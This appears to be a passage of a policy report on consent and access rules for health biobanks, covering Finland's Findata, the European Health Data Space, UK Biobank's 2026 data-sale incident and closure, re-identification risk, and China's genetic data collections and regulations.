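England's health service twice tried presumed consent with GP records. The first programme, care.data, would have copied these records into a central database and linked them to hospital records. In January 2014 the health service sent 26.5 million households a leaflet that did not name the programme or include an opt-out form. Newspapers then reported that actuaries working on insurance had obtained hospital data on 47 million patients. Officials paused care.data in February and closed it in 2016. By then about 1.2 million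 people had told the health service not to share their data.

In May 2021 the health service announced a similar collection and gave patients about six weeks to object. More than a million people opted out in June, bringing the total to about three million, or 5% of patients. The government postponed the start to September and then suspended the plan without setting a new date.

The missing 5% would have done little harm to most research. By Meng's formula, a database missing 5% of people would misstate an average by about one-eighteenth as much as UK Biobank does, if the correlation between health and taking part were the same in both. The political reaction did much more damage because it stopped the collection for everyone, which shows that a government relying on presumed consent can lose access to the records of people who never objected.

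Researchers at Sweden's Karolinska Institute planned to recruit 500,000 volunteers for LifeGene and asked each of them for consent. In December 2011 the data protection regulator ruled that "future research" was too vague a purpose for people to agree to, although Britain and Estonia accepted much the same wording. Recruitment stopped until parliament passed a special law two years later. LifeGene eventually enrolled about 50,000 people, a tenth of its target. The legal dispute may not be the only reason for the shortfall, but Estonia, also a small country, built a successful biobank with a clear law and steady funding.

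### Does weaker consent make research faster?

Requiring each person's consent sometimes limits research, especially when researchers need everyone's data at once. In spring 2020 the British government used emergency powers to let researchers use GP records to study COVID-19. Within weeks, a team had analysed the records of 17 million adults to find out who was most likely to die of the disease, which it could not have done in that time if it had needed consent from each of them.

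Weaker consent rules can also let researchers study people who rarely volunteer, such as those with severe mental illness. Denmark has stored dried blood spots from nearly all newborns since 1982, and an ethics committee can let researchers use them without asking each person. The iPSYCH project used this rule to select about 141,000 people, most of whom had a psychiatric or developmental diagnosis.

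Researchers often wait a long time even when they don't need consent forms. Finland is a useful test because it changed the procedures for using health records without changing its consent rules. Finnish register studies need neither consent nor ethics approval (TEHDAS, *Country visit Finland*, 2023). But under the Secondary Use Act of 2019, a new agency, Findata, approves most requests to combine records from several organisations, and researchers must analyse the data in audited secure environments.

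Many researchers blame the Act for delays. *European health regulations reduce registry-based research* (Brück, Sanmark and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 survey of 430 doctors, in which 79% said that getting a permit had become more complicated, 55% said that their projects had been delayed, and 42% said that they had not started a study because of such problems. Doctors with complaints may have been more likely to answer, so Brück and colleagues also counted permits. Extending the trend from before the Act, they estimated that Finland issued 47% fewer permits in 2023 than it would have without the Act.

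That figure is probably too high. Brück and colleagues counted each Findata permit once, although the average permit covered between 2.2 and 2.6 university hospitals. Counting each hospital separately, as they did when charting the totals, would reduce the shortfall to between 26% and 31%. They also acknowledge that researchers may now apply for fewer but larger permits. Still, a fall of a quarter would be substantial, and the Act seems to have discouraged some research.

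Waiting times have improved since the first years, when some applicants waited up to 14 months for Findata. By 2024 the median decision took 82 days, according to Quantify Research's *Quantify leads with most Findata permits issued in 2024* (2025). Researchers must also wait for the data after receiving a permit. In *Act on the Secondary Use of Health and Social Data*, the University of Eastern Finland advises them to allow three to six months for the application and decision, then another three to six for the data. Findata did not cause all the delays, since Statistics Finland's *Solutions are sought to reduce backlog in research services* (2020) reported in January 2020 a wait of nearly 12 months for complicated requests to its own service.

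Researchers elsewhere face similar waits. Forster, Garcia Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *User journeys in cross-European secondary use of health data*, describe a study of heart disease in Denmark, Finland, France and Norway. In 2022 its researchers could expect to wait about six months for a permit and six more for the data. Some teams waited 18 months, which left them less than six months for the analysis. In France, officials rejected one computing environment because its foreign ownership might increase the risk of a data breach, and the team had to accept a sample of 12 million people instead of the whole population. For Sweden, *Long-term electoral participation among Swedish survivors of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami* gives typical waits of three months for ethical review and six for data. In Norway the wait can reach two years, according to *Wealth and mortality among late-middle-aged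 individuals in Norway*.

The Danish team that answered Donald Trump's claims about paracetamol in under seven months was unusually fast. Forster and colleagues note that Danish and Finnish universities had established routes to the data that outsiders lacked. Having staff to prepare the files and experience with the system probably speeds up research more than removing a consent form does.

Finland has loosened its rules. The Act stopped applying to register data for clinical trials in January 2026, as Fimea's *Amendments to the Act on the Secondary Use* (2025) explains. Other researchers can submit one central application or separate ones. They may also get permission to use secure environments that Finland has not audited, which should make it easier to work with foreign partners. In 2024 all nine approved environments were in Finland, so an international team that wanted to analyse individual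 records together had to bring everyone's data there.

### The European Health Data Space

The European Union is adopting a system much like Finland's. Its European Health Data Space became law on 26 March 2025, but most of its research rules will apply only from March 2029, according to Sidley's *Navigating the European Health Data Space Regulation*. Researchers will apply to a national health data access body for a permit instead of seeking consent for each study. People will be able to opt out, except in cases of overriding public interest, according to Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare*.

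In 2026 officials were still working out how to run it. In March, Misek set out advice for the national bodies in *D8.1 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out* (2026). On 1 September the European Commission published draft technical rules for the network that will connect these bodies and asked for comments by the end of the month (Europalov, *(Under forberedelse) Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU*, 2026).

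The new system will not include genetic data until March 2031, and member states may set stricter conditions for these data and for biobanks. It will therefore help researchers study medicines and diagnoses sooner than it helps them search for disease genes. It may also make each European country's records less exclusive, because researchers elsewhere in the Union will have a common way to apply for them.

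### Research consent and police DNA in China

Chinese law requires more explicit consent for genetic research than Nordic law does for registry studies. The Chinese requirements apply to human genetic resources, a legal category covering human samples that contain genetic material and the information derived from them. A 2019 regulation requires researchers to explain the purpose and possible health effects, get written consent, and let people withdraw at any time. The government revised its detailed rules in November 2026 but kept the requirement for prior informed consent, according to Xinhua's *China issues revised rules on management of human genetic resources* (2026). The rules also restrict exports.

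The 2019 regulation leaves criminal investigations to other laws, and Chinese police have collected DNA from huge numbers of people who were not suspected of any crime. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, estimated in 2022 that police had taken samples from between a quarter and a third of Tibet's population since 2016. People cannot consent freely when a police officer asks for their DNA. Police collection and research have also not been reliably kept separate. In 2024 a genetics journal retracted 18 papers by researchers in China over concerns about consent.

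Even so, a police database is a poor substitute for a biobank. A standard forensic profile records a few dozen short stretches of DNA that differ between people. That is enough to identify someone or find their relatives, but it reveals almost nothing about disease. To use the samples for medical research, scientists would have to genotype or sequence them again and link them to health records.

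## Open and closed access to the data

A biobank's access rules determine who can learn from the data that its consent rules allow it to hold. Studies of gene sequences, cell lines and satellite images suggest that wider access leads to more research, but wider access also makes data harder to control. In April 2026, sellers on a Chinese website offered the records of UK Biobank's participants, and the charity responded by shutting all researchers, including those in Britain, out of its platform.

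### From free download to company-only use

Under controlled access, only approved researchers can use the data, for approved projects and under contract. On a secure research platform, they must also analyse the data on computers that the data holder controls, and may take out only results.

| Arrangement | Example | What researchers get | Cost in speed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free download | NHANES; FinnGen's summary statistics | Files, without applying | None | Nobody can recall a copy |
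| Controlled download | UK Biobank, 2012–2024 | Their own copy of individual records | An application | The holder relies on promises to keep copies safe and delete them |
| Secure platform | UK Biobank since 2024; Finland's Findata | Use of individual records on controlled computers | An application, new tools and checks on results | Shared passwords, and records disguised as results |
| Remote queries | OpenSAFELY | Results only | As above, and no browsing of the records | Repeated queries can reveal individuals |
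| Company-only | deCODE | Nothing, unless they collaborate | None for insiders, no limit for others | Few outsiders can check the findings |

Many collections combine several of these. FinnGen, for instance, publishes its summary statistics but controls access to individual records.

Researchers who download the data can use their own software and computers, but those who work on a platform have to use the tools it provides, and some can't do their work there at all. When UK Biobank stopped most downloads in 2024, scientists abroad who study body scans objected that its platform lacked tools for analysing images, and UK Biobank had to create exemptions.

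OpenSAFELY, the English platform that researchers used to analyse 17 million adults' records in 2020, goes further by not letting researchers see the records. They write and test code on dummy data, the platform runs it on the real records, and staff check the results before releasing them. According to *Onboarding new users*, OpenSAFELY offers every user technical support and a "co-piloting service", which suggests that people need considerable help to work this way.

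### What happens when access gets easier

Data holders may open the datasets that are already most useful, so comparing open datasets with closed ones reveals little about the effect of openness. To avoid this problem, economists have studied cases in which access changed for reasons unrelated to scientific value.

Heidi Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied the race to sequence the human genome between the public Human Genome Project and the American company Celera. Celera let academics use its sequences for free in non-commercial research, but companies had to pay, and nobody could pass the data on. The restrictions on each gene ended once the public project had sequenced it too, and by 2003 it had sequenced them all. Williams compared the 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced in 2001 with genes already in the public domain, and also tracked what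 changed as Celera's genes became public. She estimated that the restrictions reduced later research and genetic tests by 20–30%. The affected genes did not catch up in the following years, even though the restrictions had lasted two years at most.

This study is the most relevant of the economic studies because it concerns human genetic data and fairly mild restrictions. But it compared research on Celera's genes with research on public ones, so if scientists switched from Celera's genes to public ones, total research fell by less than 20–30%. Restrictions on one biobank could similarly lead researchers to move to another collection if a suitable one exists.

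*How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) compared human genes in successful patent applications with those in unsuccessful ones and found that, on average, patents had little effect on later research. One possible reason this result differs from the Celera result is that a patent is a public document, whereas Celera restricted access to the data themselves. For biobanks, this suggests that letting researchers patent their findings does less harm than limiting who can see the data.

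Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, studied biological resource centres, which store living materials such as cell lines, verify their identity, and send copies to any qualified scientist. Scientists tend to deposit their most important materials, so Furman and Stern looked at whole collections that had moved to a centre because, for example, a laboratory lost its funding or a scientist changed jobs. They compared citations of the papers that first described the materials with citations of similar papers, before and after the move. The citation rate rose by more than half in their more cautious estimates and more than doubled in others.

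Part of this gain probably came from the checking rather than from access. A biobank that processes all its samples the same way provides a similar service, so the study supports central, well-run collections as well as open ones. The study is weaker evidence of how many discoveries openness adds, because a citation may only mean that a scientist used one cell line instead of another.

*Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) studied images from the American Landsat satellites. After a period of private control, the price of an image fell from about $4,000 to $600, and buyers could share their copies. Cheap images became available for some places sooner than for others, so the researchers could compare these places over time, using about 24,000 papers on almost 3,000 locations. Cheaper access led to substantially more papers and more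 highly cited ones. The gains were largest for scientists in developing countries and at lower-ranked institutions, who often studied neglected regions near their homes. In a separate study of earlier Landsat images, Nagaraj found that significant gold discoveries nearly doubled in a region once the satellites had mapped it.

Satellite images of farmland raise few privacy concerns, so opening them carried much less risk than opening medical records would. The economists also studied a large fall in price, whereas UK Biobank's researchers already pay modest fees and mostly lose time when rules get stricter. The finding about who benefits probably applies to biobanks too. Progress Educational Trust's *200000 whole genomes sequenced by UK Biobank available to researchers* quotes Omar Yaxmehen Bello-Chavolla, a physician and statistician in Mexico City, who called UK Biobank's availability "crucial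 for researchers in low- and middle-income countries". However, a government that wants its biobank to give the country an advantage might not welcome that result.

No comparable study of UK Biobank seems to exist. The effect of its opening in 2012 would be hard to study because researchers everywhere gained access at once, leaving no comparison group.

### UK Biobank's years of downloads

UK Biobank's founders decided before recruitment that academic and company researchers in any country would have access on the same terms, and participants agreed to this when they joined. UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) describes the access rules. Institutions had to show a record of health research and could not be under British, American or European sanctions. They signed a three-year contract that barred them from passing the data on and required them to delete it when the project ended.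 They also had to publish their findings and return their results for others to use.

At first each team received only the data it needed for a specific question. After the genotypes became available in 2016–17, teams could take much broader datasets and explore them. Applications from abroad then rose sharply, particularly from the United States. The charity also wanted more users in China, and in 2019 the head of the Medical Research Council, one of its main public funders, attended a meeting in Beijing meant to encourage them. By the time the cohort's whole genomes were ready, more than 30,000 researchers from over 90 countries had registered, according to UKRI.

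Those genomes were too large to send out, so Wellcome provided £20 million for a cloud platform, which opened to all approved researchers in September 2021. Researchers could still download nearly everything except the whole genomes until mid-2024, when the platform became the default for all data.

By then, more than 4,000 projects had received copies of the data. About 3,000 were still running and could keep their copies until their contracts ended. About 1,200 of these remained in April 2026, and the last are due to finish by April 2027. Around 200 institutions are also exempt from the download ban, typically until the end of 2026.

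About 700 institutions have not confirmed that they deleted their UK Biobank data after their contracts expired. The biobank can audit them, but an audit can't prove that nobody kept a copy on another disk. A few researchers have also published participants' data by accident, when they uploaded it with the analysis code that journals often ask them to post on public websites such as GitHub.

Whatever rules Britain adopts now, it can no longer stop a determined rival from getting the data that researchers downloaded before mid-2024. But the whole genomes never left UK Biobank's platform in bulk, and old copies become less useful over time because they lack new diagnoses. The government still has some control over the data UK Biobank adds in future.

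### How the data reached a marketplace

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to report that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers that mentioned UK Biobank. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone could download for free, but three appeared to offer records of individual participants.

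The first listing advertised tables on all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes. UK Biobank's analysts used data in a screenshot from the seller to trace the tables to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital in China. The project's leader told UK Biobank that a postgraduate who was not registered for the project had used a colleague's login, exported the data and offered them for sale. Another listing came from Tongji Hospital, where the project's leader gave a similar account of a temporary employee.

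The remaining case is still unexplained. A screenshot in the listing showed participant codes that UK Biobank had issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. But when the hospital obtained the seller's dataset, analysts matched it to a different project, led by Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. UK Biobank banned the Beijing hospital and its partner, the China-Japan Union Hospital, but may reconsider when the investigation ends. The Second Xiangya and Tongji hospitals also lost access.

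UK Biobank believes nobody bought data through these listings, but it relies heavily on what the hospitals have reported, much of which it cannot verify. Its own contractor obtained an extract of the data in the Tongji listing. UK Biobank was already paying that contractor to search the internet for leaked data, but the contractor had not spotted any of the listings.

The platform blocked researchers from downloading the original files but let them download files they had created, so that they could take out their results. Anyone with a login could therefore copy participants' records into a new file, alter it slightly and export it as a result. UK Biobank prohibited this and trained its users to follow the rule, but no person or program checked the files before they left the platform. The company that ran the platform looked for unusual downloads only after they had happened.

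The charity already knew about this gap. In 2025 it had agreed with the government and the health service to keep GP records off the platform until it had a system for checking outputs, and it was already looking for suppliers when the tip-off arrived. The other data stayed on the platform without such checks.

### The closure and the slow reopening

UK Biobank told the government about the listings on 20 April, and Alibaba had removed them by the next morning. At the government's request, UK Biobank closed the platform to all researchers on the morning of 23 April, shortly before Ian Murray's statement to the House of Commons, which stopped analyses that were still running. According to Parallel Parliament, Murray told MPs that the suspension would last until a new system controlled what approved researchers could download.

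The charity emailed 28,582 researchers that day and told them to expect access again in early May. At that stage it planned a fairly simple fix. *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* told participants there would be a strict limit on the size of files leaving the platform, with daily monitoring.

A limit on file size would have been a poor way to stop individual records from leaving the platform. A genome-wide association study of 10 million variants, at about 60 characters per variant, produces a file of around 600 megabytes that contains no individual records. A table with 100 characters on each of 500,000 participants is only about 50 megabytes, so a limit low enough to stop it would also stop the legitimate results. The Oversight Committee, which UK Biobank's board set up to investigate, instead recommended keeping the platform closed until a person or an automated system could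 inspect the contents of each file.

UK Biobank estimates that checking every file by hand would require more than 80 full-time staff. If each cost £50,000 a year, the total would be over £4 million a year. UK Biobank therefore wants software to approve the simple cases and pass the doubtful ones to people. The committee has scheduled the software for April to June 2027, somewhat later than the "early 2027" that researchers have heard.

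In *UKB-RAP*, Collins (2026) announced that the platform would reopen in stages from September. At first, researchers could run analyses but not export any results. A manual check with limited capacity would follow later in the year, and the automated one in 2027. Every project would get six extra months. Only institutions that had completed their training and annual reports, and had deleted the data from finished projects, would regain access.

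The platform had not reopened by the end of September. According to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, outside experts had to confirm that it was secure, and the public bodies supplying health records had to be satisfied too. On 22 October Collins announced that an independent security company had approved the platform, but that the platform still needed permission from the government and the bodies that control health service data, according to the Chinese news outlet Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a meeting on 16 December about the "staged reopening", but gives no date for the reopening itself. The closure has therefore lasted more than six months, although UK Biobank first expected it to last about two weeks.

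New projects have waited longer. UK Biobank stopped accepting applications and aims to resume in late 2026. It has also postponed its next data release to the first half of 2027, according to *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026). It won't release any newly linked health records, including GP records, until the output checks are in place. This delays research on dementia and depression in particular.

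### How participants reacted

UK Biobank wrote to the roughly 425,000 participants it could still contact. The remaining participants had died, withdrawn, asked not to be contacted again or moved without leaving an address. By 22 May, 276 people had asked to withdraw, of whom 158 had confirmed their decision, 9 had changed their minds and 109 were undecided. The confirmed withdrawals were about one in 2,700 of the people contacted, too few to affect any study.

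The reaction was much milder than the mass opt-out from England's planned collection of GP records in 2021. UK Biobank's participants had volunteered and signed a form, so they probably cared more about the research. Earlier press reports about Chinese researchers using the data had led to 166 withdrawals, slightly more than the sale listings had by late May. Many participants who contacted the charity were angry mainly because they had heard the news from the media first. The charity did not start emailing participants until 28 April, and it sent the last letters on 7 May.

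Withdrawals are an incomplete measure of trust. An unhappy participant may stay in the study but ignore the next invitation to a scan. Other people may refuse to join Our Future Health, and nobody has measured that.

### What the closure shows about dependence

The closure is a rare test of what happens when a major biobank becomes unavailable. Thousands of projects depended on this single resource, and British researchers lost access on the same morning as everyone else, even though the data were held in Britain. Researchers wrote to UK Biobank about missed thesis deadlines, conference papers and milestones in funded projects.

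A country could avoid this by running a second platform or by letting trusted domestic institutions keep copies, though keeping copies would bring back the problem that nobody can track them. UK Biobank's status as an independent charity made little practical difference, since it closed the platform at the government's request and needs official approval to reopen it.

It is too early to tell how the closure affected discoveries, because papers published in 2026 mostly report analyses that researchers finished before April. A delay of six or eight months is short compared with the time it takes to turn a genetic discovery into a drug, but it could still set back a doctoral student or a small company. Published summary statistics remained available, so researchers could continue with meta-analyses and Mendelian randomisation.

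Economists could later use the 1,200 projects with downloaded data to measure the effect. Those teams could presumably keep working, whereas teams that relied on the platform had to stop. If the two groups had been publishing at similar rates before April 2026, a gap that opened in 2027 would be a reasonable estimate of the harm. The comparison would be imperfect because projects with downloads are older and closer to finishing. It would also leave out projects that nobody started because applications were closed.

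### How easily someone could identify a participant

UK Biobank removes names, addresses, exact dates of birth and health service numbers before releasing data. It also withholds rare occupations and doctors' free-text notes, blurs faces in brain scans, and gives participants' locations only to within a square kilometre or a similar area. It knows of no case since 2012 in which anyone identified a participant without that participant's help. This is reassuring, but there may be cases it doesn't know of, because someone who identified a participant secretly would have no reason to report it.

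Removing names does not make a medical history anonymous, because a few ordinary facts can together identify a person. Suppose someone knows a participant's sex and month and year of birth. Participants' ages span 30 years, so these facts divide 500,000 people into 720 groups of about 700 each. If 5% have had a hip replacement, about 35 people in the participant's group will have had one. If the operations are spread evenly over 15 years, also knowing the month and year of the participant's operation reduces the expected number of other matches to about 0.2. A record that fits would then probably be the participant's, and it would reveal their other diagnoses.

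This works only if the snooper knows that the person is in UK Biobank. Otherwise, three or four others among the 9.2 million people UK Biobank invited would be expected to match the same facts, so a record that seemed to fit a neighbour would be the neighbour's only about a quarter of the time. Participants can therefore protect themselves by being careful about mentioning online that they take part, and UK Biobank advises caution about what they share there.

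Each person's DNA is unique, but identifying someone from it requires another sample for comparison. The Oversight Committee considers the risk of identification relatively small in practice, which may be too optimistic because many people have put their DNA on genealogy websites. Erlich and colleagues estimated in 2018 that about 60% of Americans of European descent had a third cousin or closer relative in a database of 1.28 million people. An investigator can often use such a match and family trees to identify a particular person. The three listings seem to have offered tables rather than genomes, but many projects downloaded genotypes before 2024.

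The committee acknowledges that nobody has good estimates of the overall risk and wants UK Biobank to commission research on it with other data holders. The committee is particularly concerned about AI, which could make it easier to combine medical records with social media posts. A model trained on participants' records may also memorise and reproduce some of them, so the checks on outputs will have to cover trained models as well as tables.

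### What federated analysis can protect

With federated analysis, outside researchers can analyse the records without receiving a copy. If UK Biobank had worked this way and checked its outputs, the postgraduate with a borrowed login could have run analyses but could not have exported a table of half a million people. Countries could also work together without sending records abroad, which matters when their laws forbid such transfers.

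Results can still reveal individuals if users can ask enough questions. Suppose that a researcher learns that the average body mass index of 101 people is 27.1, then asks about 100 of the same people and learns that their average is 27.0. The remaining person's body mass index is:

101 × 27.1 − 100 × 27.0 = 37.1

Both answers concern groups of at least 100 people, so a minimum group size would not stop this. The data holder would have to compare each request with earlier ones, or add random noise to its answers, which makes them less accurate. For a similar reason, UK Biobank already tells researchers to round small numbers in their publications.

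Summary statistics from genetic studies carry their own risk. In 2008 Homer and colleagues showed that someone who has a person's DNA can use the variant frequencies in a group to test whether that person belongs to it. Sankararaman and colleagues worked out the limits of such tests in 2009. The strength of the evidence, in standard errors, is roughly:

√(L/n)

Here L is the number of independent variants and n is the number of people in the group. With exact frequencies for 50,000 variants in 1,000 patients, the signal is about 7 standard errors, which is close to conclusive. In a group of 500,000, it is about 0.3, which is almost useless. Publishing results for a whole biobank is therefore much safer than publishing them for a small group of patients, where learning that someone took part also reveals that they have the disease.

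Federated analysis protects participants' privacy well if someone checks the queries and results, but it doesn't keep findings from a rival country. A foreign scientist who runs a genome-wide association study remotely learns the same thing as one with a copy of the data.

### The case for tighter and for wider access

Long before the listings appeared, some critics thought UK Biobank was too trusting. The British privacy group medConfidential began examining its practices in 2023. According to medConfidential's *Consolidated Biobank questions* (2026), Collins withdrew cooperation, and the group published its findings partly because of what it called UK Biobank's "lack of candour". Inoue and Viberg Johansson argue that audit logs and secure platforms are of little use unless institutions are accountable for what their staff do with the data once it is shared. They don't object to sharing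 data with companies or foreign researchers.

The incident supports this argument, because at two of the hospitals someone UK Biobank had never approved obtained a registered researcher's login. Better screening of applicants would not have helped, since the people who exported the data had not applied. Banning the whole hospital gives managers a reason to prevent unapproved use of logins, although it also punishes colleagues who did nothing wrong. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre considers ending downloads the most important change, because it removes a weakness "built on trust".

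Supporters of wide access argue that more people studying the data will discover more, and that outsiders can check one another's results. The economic studies support the first point. Participants also agreed to worldwide use, and many joined because they wanted their data to help as many patients as possible. The incident is another argument for openness, because UK Biobank learned of the sale only when an outside researcher reported it.

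Checking every file that leaves the platform deals with the weakness directly, whatever the user's nationality. Excluding particular countries, as the United States now does with some of its databases, would be less precise. It would have prevented these three exports if China had been on the list, but it would also have shut out many legitimate users and would not have stopped researchers elsewhere from posting records on GitHub.

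The British government has not chosen a general ban either. On 2 July 2026 it published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026), guidance for government-funded holders of human genomic data. It covers how holders should decide on applications and which computer and staff security rules apply. It also lists issues to consider when the applicant is outside the United Kingdom, which implies that holders will still judge foreign applications individually.

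Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* explains that the guidance focuses on the Five Safes, a framework from Britain's statistics office for judging whether the data, projects, people, computing environment and outputs are safe. UK Biobank had adopted this framework before the incident, but for "safe outputs" it reviewed the papers that researchers published and did not inspect the files they exported. Unless the government tests how each data holder applies the guidance, another biobank could follow the framework and still leave exported files uninspected.

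## What China has collected and how much it is used

Chinese scientists are among the heaviest users of UK Biobank, but few scientists outside China work with genetic data from Chinese people. Institutions in China hold DNA from far more people than UK Biobank does, and some American analysts worry that this gives China a lead. But most of this DNA is of little use for medical research. The rest has led to some important discoveries, although scientists can do less with it because Chinese law restricts its use and the data is scattered among many institutions.

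### Four kinds of collection

China has genetic data in a research cohort, state archives, commercial prenatal tests and police records. People who describe this data as one huge store are usually adding these separate collections together. In the table below, the figures for the archives and prenatal tests come from the Jamestown Foundation, and the police figure is an estimate by Moreau.

| Collection | Size | What a medical researcher can learn | What it lacks |
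|---|---|---|---|
| China Kadoorie Biobank | Over 512,000 people | How habits, genes and blood measurements relate to later illness | Genotypes for most participants |
| China National Center for Bioinformation and China National GeneBank | Over 100 petabytes in the first's main archive; over 13 in the second's by 2024 | What separate studies found, with data to recheck or combine | Later health records for most people |
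| BGI's NIFTY prenatal test | 8.4 million women worldwide | How common variants are; some genetics of pregnancy | Complete genomes, men, and usually any later illness |
| Police DNA database | Probably over 150 million profiles | Who someone is, and who their relatives are | Almost everything about disease |

Kadoorie is the only one of these collections designed to find the causes of disease. Its staff recruited adults aged 30 to 79 in five urban and five rural areas, took blood samples, and have since tracked their health through death registers, disease registers and health insurance records. By 2023 the researchers had reported genotypes for just over 100,000 participants, a fifth of the cohort.

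The main state archive, at the China National Center for Bioinformation, grew from 15 petabytes in mid-2022 to more than 100 by February 2026, when 1,272 institutions had contributed. *China races to build record biobank to rival US drugs research*, a Bloomberg story published by the Miami Herald in April 2026, reports that the China National GeneBank also stores 10 million physical samples, but these come from animals, plants and marine organisms as well as people. It says a public research centre now runs the GeneBank, whereas the Jamestown Foundation still describes BGI as its operator.

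Prenatal tests provide much less genetic information than one might expect from the number of tests. They look for extra chromosomes, such as the one that causes Down's syndrome. A pregnant woman's blood contains DNA fragments from both her and the fetus, and the laboratory counts how many come from each chromosome. This requires only a small random sample of fragments, which may cover just a tenth of the genome. At that coverage, about nine women in ten have no data at any particular variant, and the rest usually have data from only one of their two copies.

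In a group of 141,000 women, that gives about 14,000 readings of each variant, enough to estimate its frequency accurately. Finding out what the variant does is harder. A reading of one copy is half as informative as a full genotype, so the 14,000 readings would be about as useful as complete genotypes from 7,000 people. Software can improve on this considerably by inferring missing variants from neighbouring ones, but the data still contain less information per person than an ordinary biobank's.

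The police database is the largest of these collections, though its short forensic profiles are of little use to medicine. Moreau estimates it is more than seven times the size of its American equivalent, which has about 20 million profiles. Some Chinese forensic data are also held abroad. A German database of Y-chromosome profiles includes 132,000 from China, 38% of its total.

### Discoveries from Chinese data

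Kadoorie's most distinctive findings come from genetic variants that are common in East Asia and rare elsewhere. Examples include the study of alcohol and stroke and a study of Lp-PLA2, an enzyme that many researchers suspected of causing heart disease. GSK tested darapladib, a drug that blocks the enzyme, in two trials with almost 29,000 heart patients, and both failed in 2014. Two years later, a Kadoorie team reported on more than 90,000 participants, some of whom carried a variant that disables the enzyme. The carriers had no clear reduction in heart disease or stroke. If GSK had known this earlier, it might not have run the trials.

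Researchers could not have done this study with UK Biobank, because Europeans almost never carry the variant. But people in Japan and Korea also carry it, so a company would not necessarily have needed Chinese data.

Other Kadoorie results depended less on ancestry. In 2023 Im and colleagues linked alcohol to 61 diseases in Chinese men, including 33, such as gout and cataracts, that the World Health Organization had not classed as related to alcohol. In 2017 Bragg and colleagues found that participants with diabetes died at twice the rate of those without it. The ratio was 2.2 in rural areas and 1.8 in cities, which suggests that rural patients got worse care. That finding is useful mainly to China's health service. Kadoorie has been a less productive source of new disease genes. Its researchers reported 14 new associations with disease in 2023, when they described the first 100,000 genotypes.

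The largest published study of Chinese prenatal tests, by Liu and colleagues at BGI and elsewhere in 2018, used data from 141,431 women. It linked the gene *NRG1* to having twins and found several associations with height and body mass index. In 2024 Xiao and colleagues studied only 20,900 women but had 104 measurements from their pregnancies. They found 410 associations, 116 of them new, and 83 of the new ones held up on retesting. They thought 31 might be specific to pregnancy. These would be hard to find in UK Biobank, whose participants were at least 40 when they joined. The smaller study's success suggests that linking prenatal tests to medical records is more useful than collecting millions of tests without those records.

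### BGI and the Chinese military

In 2021 Reuters reported, after examining more than 100 scientific and company publications, that BGI had developed its prenatal test with Chinese military institutions, including the army's General Hospital. It also reported that the China National GeneBank held genetic data on more than 500 women who took the test abroad. BGI denied providing data from the test to the Chinese authorities for national security or defence purposes. The Jamestown Foundation points out that Chinese law requires organisations to cooperate with state intelligence work. The government could therefore demand the data, but this isn't evidence that it has.

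Moreau thinks some of the claims about the military go too far, including the claim that BGI developed the prenatal test with the military. Of 6,935 research papers involving BGI, Moreau found only 25 with co-authors from the People's Liberation Army, or about 0.4%. Most of these described ordinary medical research with army hospitals. The two that worried Moreau were about adaptation to high altitude, which matters to an army with soldiers in Tibet. The low count is good evidence against a large, open collaboration, though a search of published papers could not detect secret work.

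Moreau is much more critical of BGI on privacy. Photographs taken at the GeneBank in May 2017 show a screen listing 1.99 million samples in a global database of prenatal tests and 1.77 million in a Chinese one. If the global figure includes the Chinese one, about 220,000 samples came from women abroad, far more than the 500 in the Reuters report. Moreau infers that researchers in mainland China probably had access to them. BGI's privacy policy also lets it keep genetic data it considers anonymous, and Moreau regards the risk of using its sequencing services as unacceptable. Moreau also confirmed that a BGI subsidiary had done forensic DNA work in Xinjiang, but found that American suppliers were at least as important there.

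Foreign women therefore have good reason to worry about their privacy. Data from the tests would be less useful to a Chinese drug company, because the tests read little of each woman's genome and BGI would rarely know which diseases she later developed.

### How China's rules developed

China has restricted foreign access to its people's DNA since 1998, before most countries had biobanks. That year's rules asserted state sovereignty over human genetic resources and required approval to collect them, send them abroad or study them with foreign partners. In 2018 the science ministry published its penalties against several institutions, including AstraZeneca and BGI.

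In BGI's case, which dated from 2015, the ministry punished the company for sending genetic data abroad without permission for a study of depression with the University of Oxford. The study was one of the most successful genetic collaborations between China and the West. It compared 5,303 Chinese women who had recurrent depression with 5,337 healthy women, and found two regions of the genome that were among the first to be reliably linked to depression.

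In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies. The Jamestown Foundation says the scandal persuaded China's leaders to tighten control. The 2019 regulation formally covered genetic information as well as physical samples. It barred foreign organisations from collecting or storing Chinese genetic resources in China, so they need a Chinese partner. The partner must have full access to all data from the joint project and receive a backup copy.

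The Biosecurity Law, which China's legislature passed in October 2020, strengthened these controls. Anyone who provides genetic information to a foreign organisation must first notify the government and give it a backup copy. Fines can reach 5 million yuan (about $700,000), or 10 million for foreign violators.

The 2023 implementing rules defined human genetic resource information as data on genes and genomes, and excluded clinical records, body scans, and protein and metabolite measurements. The genetic resource rules therefore would not apply if a Chinese hospital shared brain scans with a foreign team, although China's privacy and data security laws might still prevent the sharing.

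The rules seem to have kept nearly all genetic data in China. Moreau writes that essentially none leaves without a licence and that the government grants few licences. Moreau also has the impression that Western scientists are giving up on research with Chinese participants, but bases this on a small number of conversations.

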